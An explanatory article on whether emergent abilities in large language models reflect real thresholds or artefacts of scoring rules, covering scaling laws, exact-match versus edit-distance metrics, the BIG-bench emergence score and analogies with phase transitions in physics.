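# How the choice of metric decides whether an AI trend looks continuous

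## Smooth loss, sudden abilities and the terms of the dispute

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by scoring a series of models and plotting the scores against a quantity such as model size, the computing power used in training or release date. Extending the curve is the simplest way to forecast what later models will do, and it works far better when the curve is smooth than when it stays flat and then jumps. The same large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often produce both kinds of curve, depending on the metric, which is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a number. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about how much of the difference comes from the metric and how much from the models.

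### Next-token prediction and the scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, a token averages about 0.7 of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm runs the network over billions of tokens of existing text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to give more probability to the tokens that came next in that text. To generate text with the trained model, software picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

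Pretraining loss, technically called cross-entropy loss, is the average error of these predictions, and lower is better. The loss for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in twenty gives 3.0. Equivalently, p = e^(−loss), so a falling loss on a token means its probability is rising.

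In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens and found that the final loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute. When only model size limited performance, the fit was L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Each doubling of N therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponents for data and compute were about 0.095 and 0.050, so using ten times the compute efficiently lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The GPT-3 paper extended the compute trend by another two orders of magnitude and found little or no departure from it.

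Kaplan and colleagues expected the line to flatten before the loss reached zero, since no model could predict every word that people write. Later researchers therefore added a constant to the formula, which *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes as the irreducible loss, or the entropy of natural text. A widely used version from 2022 has three terms, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains: the loss of an ideal model, a penalty for having only N parameters, and a penalty for training on a finite sample. There is also no agreed theory of why the power law holds, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason unclear. The smoothness of the loss is therefore an observed regularity, although it has been remarkably durable.

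### Scores that stayed flat and then climbed

Most people want language models to do things like add, translate or write programs, so they test them on downstream tasks, which measure abilities other than predicting text. GPT-3's developers gave ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 problems each to eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. A typical problem was "What is 48 plus 76?" Answers were scored by exact match, so 124 earns 1, while 123 and 7 both earn 0.

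*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) made the resulting curve for three-digit addition well known. Every model under 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the model with 175 billion got 80 percent. Accuracy rose tenfold between those last two models, while the parameter count grew about thirteenfold. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, that growth would lower the loss by about 18 percent if size were the only limit. GPT-3's developers searched the training data for the 2,000 addition problems in their three-digit test and found 17, so memorisation does not explain the result.

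Many other tests use multiple-choice grading. GPT-3's developers used 374 analogy questions from an American college entrance exam. One question asks which of five word pairs has the same relationship as "audacious" and "boldness", and the options include "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy". The testers mark a question right if the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other, by however small a margin, so the model does not have to write anything. Guessing yields 20 percent, and the largest GPT-3 scored 65 percent after seeing some solved examples. On most of the word-unscrambling tasks in the same paper, and on general-knowledge questions, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size rather than staying flat and then climbing steeply.

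Ganguli and colleagues gave two other examples of abrupt improvement besides arithmetic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which guessing earns 25 percent, all versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60. A family of Google models that write short programs went from solving 6 percent of problems to 13 percent when model size doubled, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude. They explained how such jumps can coexist with a smooth loss by comparing them to the weather, where single days vary far more than seasonal averages. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of that text. This explains how a task can improve abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, but not why a particular task should improve suddenly at a particular size.

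The vocabulary of the dispute comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. Typically, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above chance. Many of their cases came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. On its arithmetic task, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training compute), while LaMDA, a Google model family, needed 68 billion parameters (10²³ operations). Unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and transliterating from the phonetic alphabet gave similar curves.

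The difference between GPT-3 and LaMDA suggests that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability, as Wei and colleagues noted. They counted 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models performed near chance while PaLM 62B, a later and smaller Google model, performed above chance. Better training data or a better architecture may explain this, but nobody had run the expensive experiment needed to separate the two.

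Doubts about the metric are as old as the claim that abilities emerge suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that BIG-bench's developers had noticed that some leaps vanished under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were stuck near chance. They still thought that the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because the same pattern appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where a model doesn't have to reproduce a long answer exactly. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the scale at which a score would start to rise sharply.

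*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports an earlier example, in which models of increasing size had to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size. But the smallest models gave no appreciable probability to the right names, larger ones put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions, and only still larger models got both right. The data support describing this as either a steady improvement or a sequence of distinct stages.

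### Three meanings of "continuous"

People who call AI progress continuous may be making any of three claims about a curve. They may mean that it has no jumps, where the value changes without passing through the values in between. They may mean that it rises gradually, with each increase in scale bringing a modest gain. Or they may mean that it is predictable, so that someone could have roughly estimated the later points from the early ones.

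OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so its results cannot show whether accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8 to 80 percent or rose steeply through the values in between. Suppose it had trained fifty models in that range and found an unbroken curve, with the whole rise in a narrow band of sizes. The scores near zero below 6 billion parameters would still not have shown where the rise would start. The curve may also have a kink, a point where it stops being flat and starts to climb without breaking.

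A quantity can also move gradually without being continuous or predictable. A share price moves in ticks of a cent, so strictly speaking it always jumps, but over a good year it rises gradually, and its past values are almost no guide to tomorrow's. A taxi meter that adds a large fixed sum every kilometre does the opposite. It stands still and then jumps, but any passenger who has watched two jumps can predict the third.

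Comparable cases occur in language models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of neural network behind all the models above, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Such an ability appears at a threshold, but anyone who knows the minimum can predict that threshold. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, fitted curves to the scores of thousands of models on a public leaderboard and saw no sharp transition on any of its twelve benchmarks. The curves were unbroken, but they bent up and down, and above a certain size (about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones) further gains became unpredictable. A leaderboard mixes models with different data and training methods, so some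 of this irregularity may have little to do with size.

Replacing an exact-match score with a measure that gives credit for partial progress may turn a broken-looking curve into a continuous one, but that does not mean a forecaster could have used the new curve to predict when models would start getting whole sums right. On Wei and colleagues' six tasks, the loss was already improving where the scores were flat, yet they still could not predict the threshold.

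### The positions, and their bearing on forecasts

One view is that the abilities really do appear at a threshold, because some tasks need a minimum depth, size or amount of training that smaller models lack. The retrieval problem shows that such minimums can exist, but not whether three-digit addition has one. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) instead attributes the apparent threshold to metrics that distort a smooth change in the models' error per token. A more recent view, which Berti and colleagues credit to Zhao and colleagues (2026), attributes it to variation between training runs. On this view, chance features of a run determine whether a model of a given size acquires the ability, and the share of models that acquire it grows smoothly with scale.

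Much of the interest in this question comes from people who worry about dangerous abilities. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that predictable loss makes large models a safer investment and so speeds up their development, even though developers cannot predict which specific skills the next model will have. They worried that a harmful skill might arrive as suddenly as addition did, after being absent from every small model that anyone had tested. Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the risks that might appear only in future models.

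Flat curves can also mislead, by suggesting that more scale won't help. The largest GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent on Word in Context, a yes-or-no test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where random guessing would score 50. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different kind of model. But PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, rose above chance after Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters, so more scale was enough.

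When a safety team tests a small model for a dangerous skill and it scores zero, what the team can conclude depends on how the skill emerges. If the skill has a true threshold, the team can infer little about the next size up unless theory can predict the threshold. If the skill improves gradually but the metric doesn't register the gains, a finer measurement of the same answers could give warning. If the outcome varies between training runs, a second model of the same size and design might already have the skill.

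## How a scoring rule changes the shape of a curve

### From one token to a whole answer

A model's answers can improve for a long time while its exact-match score stays at zero, because exact match requires every token to be right. Schaeffer and colleagues derived this effect from a power law for the loss per token, L = (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and N₀ and α are positive constants. The probability of a correct token is then p = e^(−L), which approaches 1 as the loss approaches 0. If an answer has k tokens and the errors are independent, the probability that every token is correct is p^k = e^(−kL).

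In a hypothetical series of five models, each is ten times the size of the one before and has half the loss. The answers are ten tokens long.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Probability per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens | Length right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
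| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 11.1 |

Exact match rises by less than 1 percentage point between the two smallest models, then by about 8, 20 and 25 points over the next three steps up in size. Over the same four steps, the expected number of wrong tokens falls by 2.4, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.6. The same five models therefore show growing gains when scored by exact match, but shrinking gains when scored by expected wrong tokens.

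The last column gives the number of tokens in a row that a model would get entirely right half the time. It follows from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), by which a model that succeeds at each step with probability p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps at an overall success rate of s. When s is one half, this length is 0.69 divided by the loss, so it doubles whenever the loss halves. Gains per token can therefore shrink while the length of the tasks a model can complete grows exponentially.

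Multiple-choice grading distorts progress by applying a threshold. Suppose a question has two options, and four successive models give the right one probabilities of 0.44, 0.47, 0.49 and 0.52. Their grades are 0, 0, 0 and 1, but their Brier score, the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, improves at every step. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, compares such cases to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. But a test averages over many questions, and the average climbs steeply only if many of the grades change from 0 to 1 at about the same model size.

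### How much steepness the formula can supply

When answers are longer, exact match rises at larger model sizes. On a logarithmic size axis, e^(−kL) is steepest where kL = 1, when exact match is 37 percent. A ten-token answer reaches this point at a loss of 0.1, between the fourth and fifth models, and a one-token answer reaches it at a loss of 1, which the smallest model already has. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) plots the same calculation for several chain lengths and describes longer chains as having sharper apparent thresholds. Under a power law, though, the ten-token curve has exactly the same shape on this axis as the one-token curve, shifted right by a factor of about 2,100 in model size. It looks sharper because more of the tested range falls on the flat part to the left of the rise.

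The scoring rule can explain only part of some sharp rises in accuracy. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 percent as the model grew thirteenfold. If all the sums were equally hard, accuracy would be e^(−kL), where k is the number of tokens in an answer and L is the average loss per token. For accuracy to rise that much, L would have to fall elevenfold, whatever the value of k. The growth in size would be expected to reduce overall loss by 18 percent, and the same percentage fall in L would raise accuracy from 8 to only about 13 percent. Even in the worked example, where loss falls much faster than it does for text in general, the rise from 8 to 80 percent would require a roughly 3,000-fold increase in size.

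So the loss on addition must have fallen much faster than the average loss over all text. If each answer had three tokens, the probability per token would have risen from about 0.43 to 0.93, still a large change for a thirteenfold increase. Exact match exaggerated the climb, but applying it to a gentle power law could not have produced a climb this large.

The loss in the formula also has to be reducible loss, the part above the irreducible floor. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses it to derive the same expression. If the floor were included, p would never approach 1, and models of any size would fail at long answers. The floor is high for ordinary prose but should be close to zero for a sum, which has only one correct answer.

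### Errors that are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, and in their appendix they call the assumption of a constant error rate per token "empirically false." They use both assumptions because the resulting curves resemble the published ones, but the approximation can be far off for a particular model.

Uneven difficulty is one reason. Suppose the second model's average probability of 0.61 came from two equal groups of questions, with 0.95 per token in the easy group and 0.27 in the hard one. The model would get 60 percent of the easy questions right and almost none of the hard ones, for an exact-match score of 0.30, whereas the formula gives 0.007. Anyone who averages the token probabilities before raising the result to a power will tend to underestimate the score and will put the start of the climb too late.

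Errors also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

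To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a flawless history, so length alone caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes increased, except in models that reason at length before answering.

These two effects make the formula wrong in opposite directions. When errors cluster, it predicts too low an exact-match score, because the average error rate overstates the risk of a first error, and one error is enough to fail. But if a model gets worse as the text gets longer, a prediction based on its accuracy on short answers will be too high.

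Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the formula on other grounds. They argue that roughly 5 to 10 percent of tokens carry most of the risk of error. They are responding to a common argument that uses the formula to conclude that language models must fail at long outputs, since a 1 percent error rate per token leaves only a 37 percent chance of getting 100 tokens right.

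Concentrating the risk makes little difference until the answer gets longer. Ten key tokens with a 10 percent error rate each, among 90 safe ones, give a 35 percent chance of success. At 200 tokens, the uniform error rate gives a 13 percent chance, but if the longer answer contains only one more key token, the chance is still 31 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled this account from other people's studies and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured its quantities together on one benchmark. It is therefore better treated as a hypothesis about why the formula fails than as a replacement for the formula.

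### Zeros on a small test

Even where the formula holds, a test may have too few questions to detect the success rates the formula predicts. With 200 questions, the lowest score above zero is 0.5 percent. The second model in the table has a true success rate of 0.7 percent and about a one in four chance of getting all 200 questions wrong. For the smallest model, that chance is 99 percent. A chart could easily show both models at zero, although the second is about 150 times more likely than the smallest to get a question right.

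Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test, and set it at 1 divided by the number of questions. A test would need about 440 questions to have a 95 percent chance of showing at least one correct answer from the second model, and about 66,000 for the smallest. Scoring individual tokens takes far fewer questions. The same 200 questions contain 2,000 tokens, and the smallest model should get more than a third of them right.

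Multiple-choice tests have a related problem, since guessing earns points. On 200 questions with four options each, random guessing gives 25 percent with a standard error of about 3 points. A model whose true accuracy is 28 percent would be hard to distinguish from one that guesses at random.

A bigger test can show that a rate of 0.7 percent is above zero, but on an ordinary chart the early gains will still look like a flat line. To make them visible, the chart-maker has to change the vertical axis.

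### Rescaling a quantity and replacing it

Rescaling expresses the same quantity in different units while keeping its values in the same order. Taking logarithms is the usual example. The natural logarithms of the five true exact-match rates are −10, −5, −2.5, −1.25 and −0.625, so on a log scale the largest gain is between the two smallest models, where the original curve looked flat.

Any finite series of rising scores can form a straight line if the marks on the vertical axis are spaced so that each model is one step above the last. Here, that means placing 0.00005, 0.007, 0.08, 0.29 and 0.54 at equal intervals. A straight line is therefore weak evidence of regular progress unless someone fixed the scale in advance or later models also fall on the line. Whether one spacing is more correct than another depends on whether capability has a unit of measurement.

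Steepness, then, depends on the choice of scale. Some other features of a curve do not:

- Order is one of them. If a larger model scores below a smaller one, it does so on every rising scale. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post by the lead author of the 2022 paper that defined the term, points to tasks on which scores fall over several sizes before shooting up. No rescaling could turn those into a steady rise.
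- A true jump also survives every continuous rescaling. If the curve breaks off at one value and resumes at a higher one, the two values remain different on the new scale, however small the gap becomes. Nor can a continuous rescaling create a jump. A pass mark can, because it is itself discontinuous.
- Models with the same score will have the same score on any other scale, so a flat stretch stays flat. A measured zero cannot even appear on a logarithmic axis, since zero has no logarithm.

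Kinks are less robust to a change of scale. If a curve changes abruptly from a slow rise to a fast one, a scale with a matching kink will straighten it. But if the curve is flat before it rises, every scale leaves the flat part flat, so the point where the rise begins remains visible.

As with GPT-3's addition scores, testing a finite number of models can't prove that a jump exists, because one can always draw an unbroken curve through the points. Wei accepts that finer steps in model size might reveal a smooth curve, but argues that extrapolating from the flat part would still fail to predict the rise. This argument supports the claim that the rise is unpredictable, but not that the curve breaks.

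To detect change where a curve is flat, a researcher has to measure something else about the same answers. In the idealised table, one can calculate any column from any other, so the columns are all rescalings of a single quantity. This isn't possible with real answers, because two wrong answers both score 0 on exact match even if one has a single wrong token and the other has ten. Counting the wrong tokens adds information that the zeros don't contain, so it measures a different quantity rather than rescaling the same one.

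*StepBench* (2026) is a recent example in which the horizontal axis is the length of the task instead of the size of the model. It tests how well AI systems put the steps of real procedures in order. As the procedures grew from two steps to nine or more, the share that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ordered perfectly fell from 86.8 to 33.1 percent. A score for closeness to the reference order, based on edit distance, fell only from 86.8 to 76.6. Both scores come from the same answers, and which one matters depends on whether swapping two steps would ruin the procedure or make no difference.

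A new metric may not track the one it replaces. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, this distance first improved steadily with scale, then went flat, and that it correlated poorly with exact match.

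Measuring a different quantity does not always smooth the curve. Wei shows that even the loss on the correct answer has a large kink on the phonetic-alphabet task. Elsewhere, he plots several measures that give partial credit, and they rise sharply at the same model size as the original score.

He also questions the point of partial credit. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and of little use. Barak makes a similar argument about long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows. For such tasks, the steep curve accurately shows when the model becomes useful, although the smooth curve is also an accurate record of the progress leading up to that point. Barak adds that people often don't know how to break a hard task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it, so a smoother measure is hard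 to choose in advance.

Even a pure rescaling can change the conclusion people draw. Fogelson and colleagues compare developers whose spending on computing grows exponentially with "meek" ones on a fixed budget, who benefit only from better chips and algorithms. They prove that the gap between the two must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a win rate in chess. In a standard model of contests, a player of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). The win rate can't exceed 1, but strength has no upper limit, so the gap in strength may persist forever. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger engine doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people at chess, though it still helps someone who has to play against other engines.

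### The horizontal axis

The horizontal axis affects the shape as much as the scoring rule does. The table spaces the models by powers of ten, so exact match accelerates from row to row. On a linear axis running up to 10,000, the first four models occupy the leftmost tenth. Exact match rises steeply to 0.29 within that tenth, then gains another 0.25 over the other nine tenths. Fogelson and colleagues therefore describe accuracy as a very gradual S-curve when plotted against computing power and a more abrupt one when plotted against its logarithm.

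When Wei replotted one of his examples on a linear axis, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read. This is evidence against some critics' conclusion that the logarithmic axis creates the apparent emergence. Wei defends the logarithmic axis because developers scale models by multiplication. Google's PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. That is a good reason to use the axis when planning the next model, but it doesn't show that equal ratios of size produce equal amounts of progress.

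The worked example looks even more abrupt with loss on the horizontal axis. The two smallest models are half of the distance from a loss of 1 to a loss of 0 apart, but exact match rises by less than 1 point between them. The step from 0.125 to 0.0625 covers a sixteenth of the distance, and exact match rises by 25 points. Barak illustrates this with coins, plotting the chance that several coins all land heads against the chance that a single coin does, and then against the logarithm of the single-coin chance, which is the loss with its sign reversed.

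Plotting performance against loss instead of model size does more than rescale the horizontal axis, because two models of the same size can have different losses if they were trained differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance this way and reports tipping points that persist even with continuous metrics.

Release dates depend partly on commercial decisions, so plotting scores by date can change the shape of the curve even when the relationship between ability and size stays the same. If a developer released the five models a year apart, a chart by date would look the same as one by the logarithm of size. If a chip shortage delayed the fourth model by two years, the same scores would appear to stall. If the fourth and fifth models came out in the same month, the exact-match score would nearly double within a few weeks.

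Stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis preserves the same features as rescaling the vertical one. A flat section gets longer or shorter but stays flat, and a jump stays a jump. How suddenly a score rises depends on the quantity it is plotted against, so a claim about suddenness needs to specify that quantity.

### Sharp transitions in finite systems

Physicists and philosophers have long debated a similar mismatch between smooth equations and sudden change. When water boils or a magnet loses its magnetism, thermodynamics, which describes heat without reference to atoms, represents the change as a singularity, a point where some quantity or its rate of change jumps or becomes infinite. Statistical mechanics explains the same behaviour through atoms, deriving every thermodynamic quantity from the partition function, a sum with one positive exponential term for each possible state of the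 system. If the sum is finite, both it and its logarithm are smooth. A strict singularity can therefore arise only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of particles and the volume grow to infinity together.

If N atoms must all point the same way, either up or down, their average direction in a magnetic field h is tanh(cNh), where c is a constant at a given temperature. This curve rises smoothly from −1 to +1, and the range of h over which most of the rise happens shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With 10²³ atoms, no instrument could distinguish the curve from a step, but it becomes a step only in the limit of infinite N.

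In *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously* (2001), the philosopher Craig Callender listed four claims that cannot all be true: real systems have finitely many particles, real systems undergo phase transitions, phase transitions occur when the partition function has a singularity, and statistical mechanics governs phase transitions. Some writers rejected the last claim and concluded that phase transitions are emergent, in the sense that the physics of the particles cannot account for them. Callender instead rejected the claim that phase transitions require a singularity. He argued that there are good practical reasons to draw a sharp break in thermodynamics, but that statistical mechanics need not contain one. In real experiments and in computer models of finite systems, the breaks look "rounded and smeared".

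Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, replied that the discontinuities are real. When a drop falls from a tap, one body of water becomes two, and he thinks the mathematics should represent that with a real break. He rejects a very steep curve as an approximation because "Smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear." He also pointed out that mean field theory, which Callender had cited as a way of handling finite systems, itself takes the infinite limit. The theory also gives the wrong exponent at the critical point, predicting that magnetisation varies as the 0.5 power of the distance from the critical temperature, while experiments give about 0.325.

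The drop is a better example of a difference in kind than of a break in a curve. Batterman accepts that molecular structure matters once the neck of water is only atoms wide, and at that scale the moment of separation is no longer sharp. His stronger point is that the fluid equations describe the water correctly before and after the break without any molecular detail. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) is closer to Callender's position. It describes phase transitions in large finite systems as "incipient singularities", which locates the transition in the real system and explains why the infinite system is such a good guide to it.

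Neural networks are finite too, and some theorists now treat them the same way. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer network that learns to copy the preceding token. Using approximations that hold for very large networks, they derived an abrupt transition for softmax attention, the mechanism in most language models, and a more gradual change for a simplified linear version. In their experiments, the softmax network's loss itself dropped sharply at about 300 training examples, so exact-match scoring cannot be the cause.

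Physicists distinguish an approaching transition from a merely steep curve by enlarging the system and checking whether the rise gets narrower, as it does for the locked atoms. Lengthening the answer in the power-law example does not narrow the rise on a logarithmic size axis. The loss in that example halves with each tenfold increase in model size, so exact match takes a 28,000-fold increase to go from 10 to 90 percent, whether the answer has ten tokens or a thousand. The longer answer only shifts the rise to larger models. If researchers found that the rise narrowed as tasks got longer, multiplying token probabilities under a power law could not explain it.

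## Scoring the same model outputs in different ways

A power law combined with exact match can produce a flat curve followed by a steep rise, but that does not show that the published examples came about this way. To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. If the same answers give a sudden curve under one metric and a gradual curve under another, the metrics must cause the difference. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, and much of the later dispute is about what its results imply.

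### Arithmetic answers from four GPT-3 models

They derived three predictions from the formula in which exact match equals the per-token probability raised to the power of the answer's length:

- If one scores the same answers by a metric that changes in proportion to the number of wrong tokens, the sudden curve should become gradual.
- A larger test should show small models occasionally getting whole answers right, at the low rates the formula implies.
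- Each extra token in the answer should multiply exact match by roughly the same factor, whereas the number of wrong tokens should grow roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

They tested these on the four models that OpenAI offered through its public interface in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The paper calls them the InstructGPT/GPT-3 family. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. Each model was shown two solved examples, then multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers or added pairs of four-digit numbers.

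Schaeffer and colleagues scored the answers by exact match and by token edit distance, the number of token corrections an answer needs. If a model gets each of k tokens wrong with probability ε, the expected distance is about kε, and slightly more if the model also writes too many or too few tokens. The distance falls in proportion to the error rate, while the exact-match score, (1 − ε)^k, changes little when ε is large and much more when ε is small.

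When the answer had four or five digits, exact match showed the familiar pattern on both tasks of low scores for the smaller models and a steep rise to the largest. Under token edit distance, the same answers improved steadily with model size. The researchers then generated more test questions and found that all four models scored above chance even on exact match. As answers got longer, exact match scores fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length, as predicted.

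Edit distance did not jump when exact match did, so the small models' wrong answers must have contained some correct digits, and more of them as the models grew. If the small models had written nonsense and the largest had written correct sums, both metrics would have jumped.

But four models are too few to show that a curve is smooth. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and most of the rise in exact match occurs between those two. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as one cause of apparent emergence, and their own test has this problem. Berti and colleagues add that the edit-distance curves are irregular at several answer lengths, and that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only a qualitative match with the formula, without error bounds or a statistical test.

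They also object that the paper plots exact match for the enlarged tests on a logarithmic vertical axis. The curve looks steady on that axis, but accuracy on the longer answers still rises from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent by the largest model. They are right that the rise is steep, since adding questions makes low scores measurable without changing the high ones. But the extra questions weaken another part of the 2022 definition, which requires smaller models to lack the ability. A model that gets three sums in a thousand right has the ability to some degree, unless one sets a minimum success rate.

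### The emergence score and BIG-bench

Several other model families with reported emergent abilities were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues could not collect new answers from them. Instead, they used the published results of BIG-bench, which often include several metrics for the same task. They reasoned that jumps caused by the models should appear under every reasonable metric for a task, while jumps caused by the scoring should appear mostly under a few metrics.

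To search for jumps they used a formula from BIG-bench's developers, the emergence score:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the difference between one model's result and the next larger model's. The score is positive if the highest result belongs to a larger model than the lowest. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models with results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The range is 85 points and the steps are 5, 10 and 70, with a median of 10, so the emergence score is 85 divided by 10, or 8.5.

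At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench showed possible emergence for any combination of task and model family. The score used to detect emergence only suggests it, so Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the cases of emergence that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. These fell under 4 metrics, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent.

This clustering fits the metric explanation. It would be stronger evidence if the paper compared the 92 percent with the share of all BIG-bench results that use those two metrics, because many of the labelled cases would use a popular metric whatever its shape. The labels also involve judgement. Wei and colleagues warned that they depend on what one counts as near-random performance, and two of them decided the labels together for that reason.

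The emergence score also has weaknesses. According to Berti and colleagues, the analysis counts a case as emergent only if it scores above 100. They think scores from 20 to 100 might also count, but their own example scores 8.5, which is below both cutoffs.

A lower cut-off would not solve the problem, because the emergence score is barely affected by the distortion that the metric explanation describes. For the five hypothetical models in the earlier table, exact match accelerates while the number of wrong tokens levels off, yet the scores are 3.5 and 4.0, ignoring the sign. Five models whose results lie on a straight line also score 4. The score is very high when most models in a series have nearly the same result, because the typical step is then close to zero. For models near chance, the size of that step may be mostly noise.

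Some of the cases labelled emergent may be flukes. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, though their figures multiply to about 88,000. Either way, some combinations would probably look emergent by chance.

BIG-bench also gives access to LaMDA's outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues could test this directly. They took tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence under multiple-choice grade and re-scored the outputs with the Brier score. The sudden rises disappeared. Picking the most probable option is itself a discontinuous rule, so this result counters the 2022 paper's argument that a lack of partial credit could not explain emergence on multiple-choice tasks.

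The evidence is thin, though. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks where changing the metric removed the signs of emergence, all within one model family.

### Making image models look emergent

If a metric can make gradual improvement look sudden, researchers should be able to create that effect on purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image models, for which they knew of no reports of abrupt transitions.

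The researchers began with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. On a standard set of small photographs, the average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a metric that counts an image as reconstructed only if its squared error is below a chosen cutoff. With suitable cutoffs, such as 0.003, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

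They also trained transformers to classify handwritten characters, and accuracy on single characters rose steadily with model size. They then gave credit only when a network classified every character in a sequence correctly. A network with 50 percent accuracy on single characters gets three in a row right about 12 percent of the time, while one with 90 percent accuracy does so about 73 percent of the time. The stricter metric produced a curve much like the published examples from language models. A similar rule had the same effect with convolutional networks, an older type of image model, on handwritten digits.

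These experiments prove that a metric can make ordinary improvement look like a sudden new ability. They don't show how often this has happened with language models, because the researchers chose the cutoffs and sequence lengths to get the effect. BIG-bench's metrics, by contrast, were set before anyone used them to argue about emergence.

### What the 2022 paper had already measured

Wei and colleagues had made a similar comparison a year earlier. They found that LaMDA's loss on six emergent tasks fell while its scores stayed near chance, and concluded that small models were improving in ways the scores didn't show. The two papers agree on this but disagree about whether it makes the later rise in scores an artefact.

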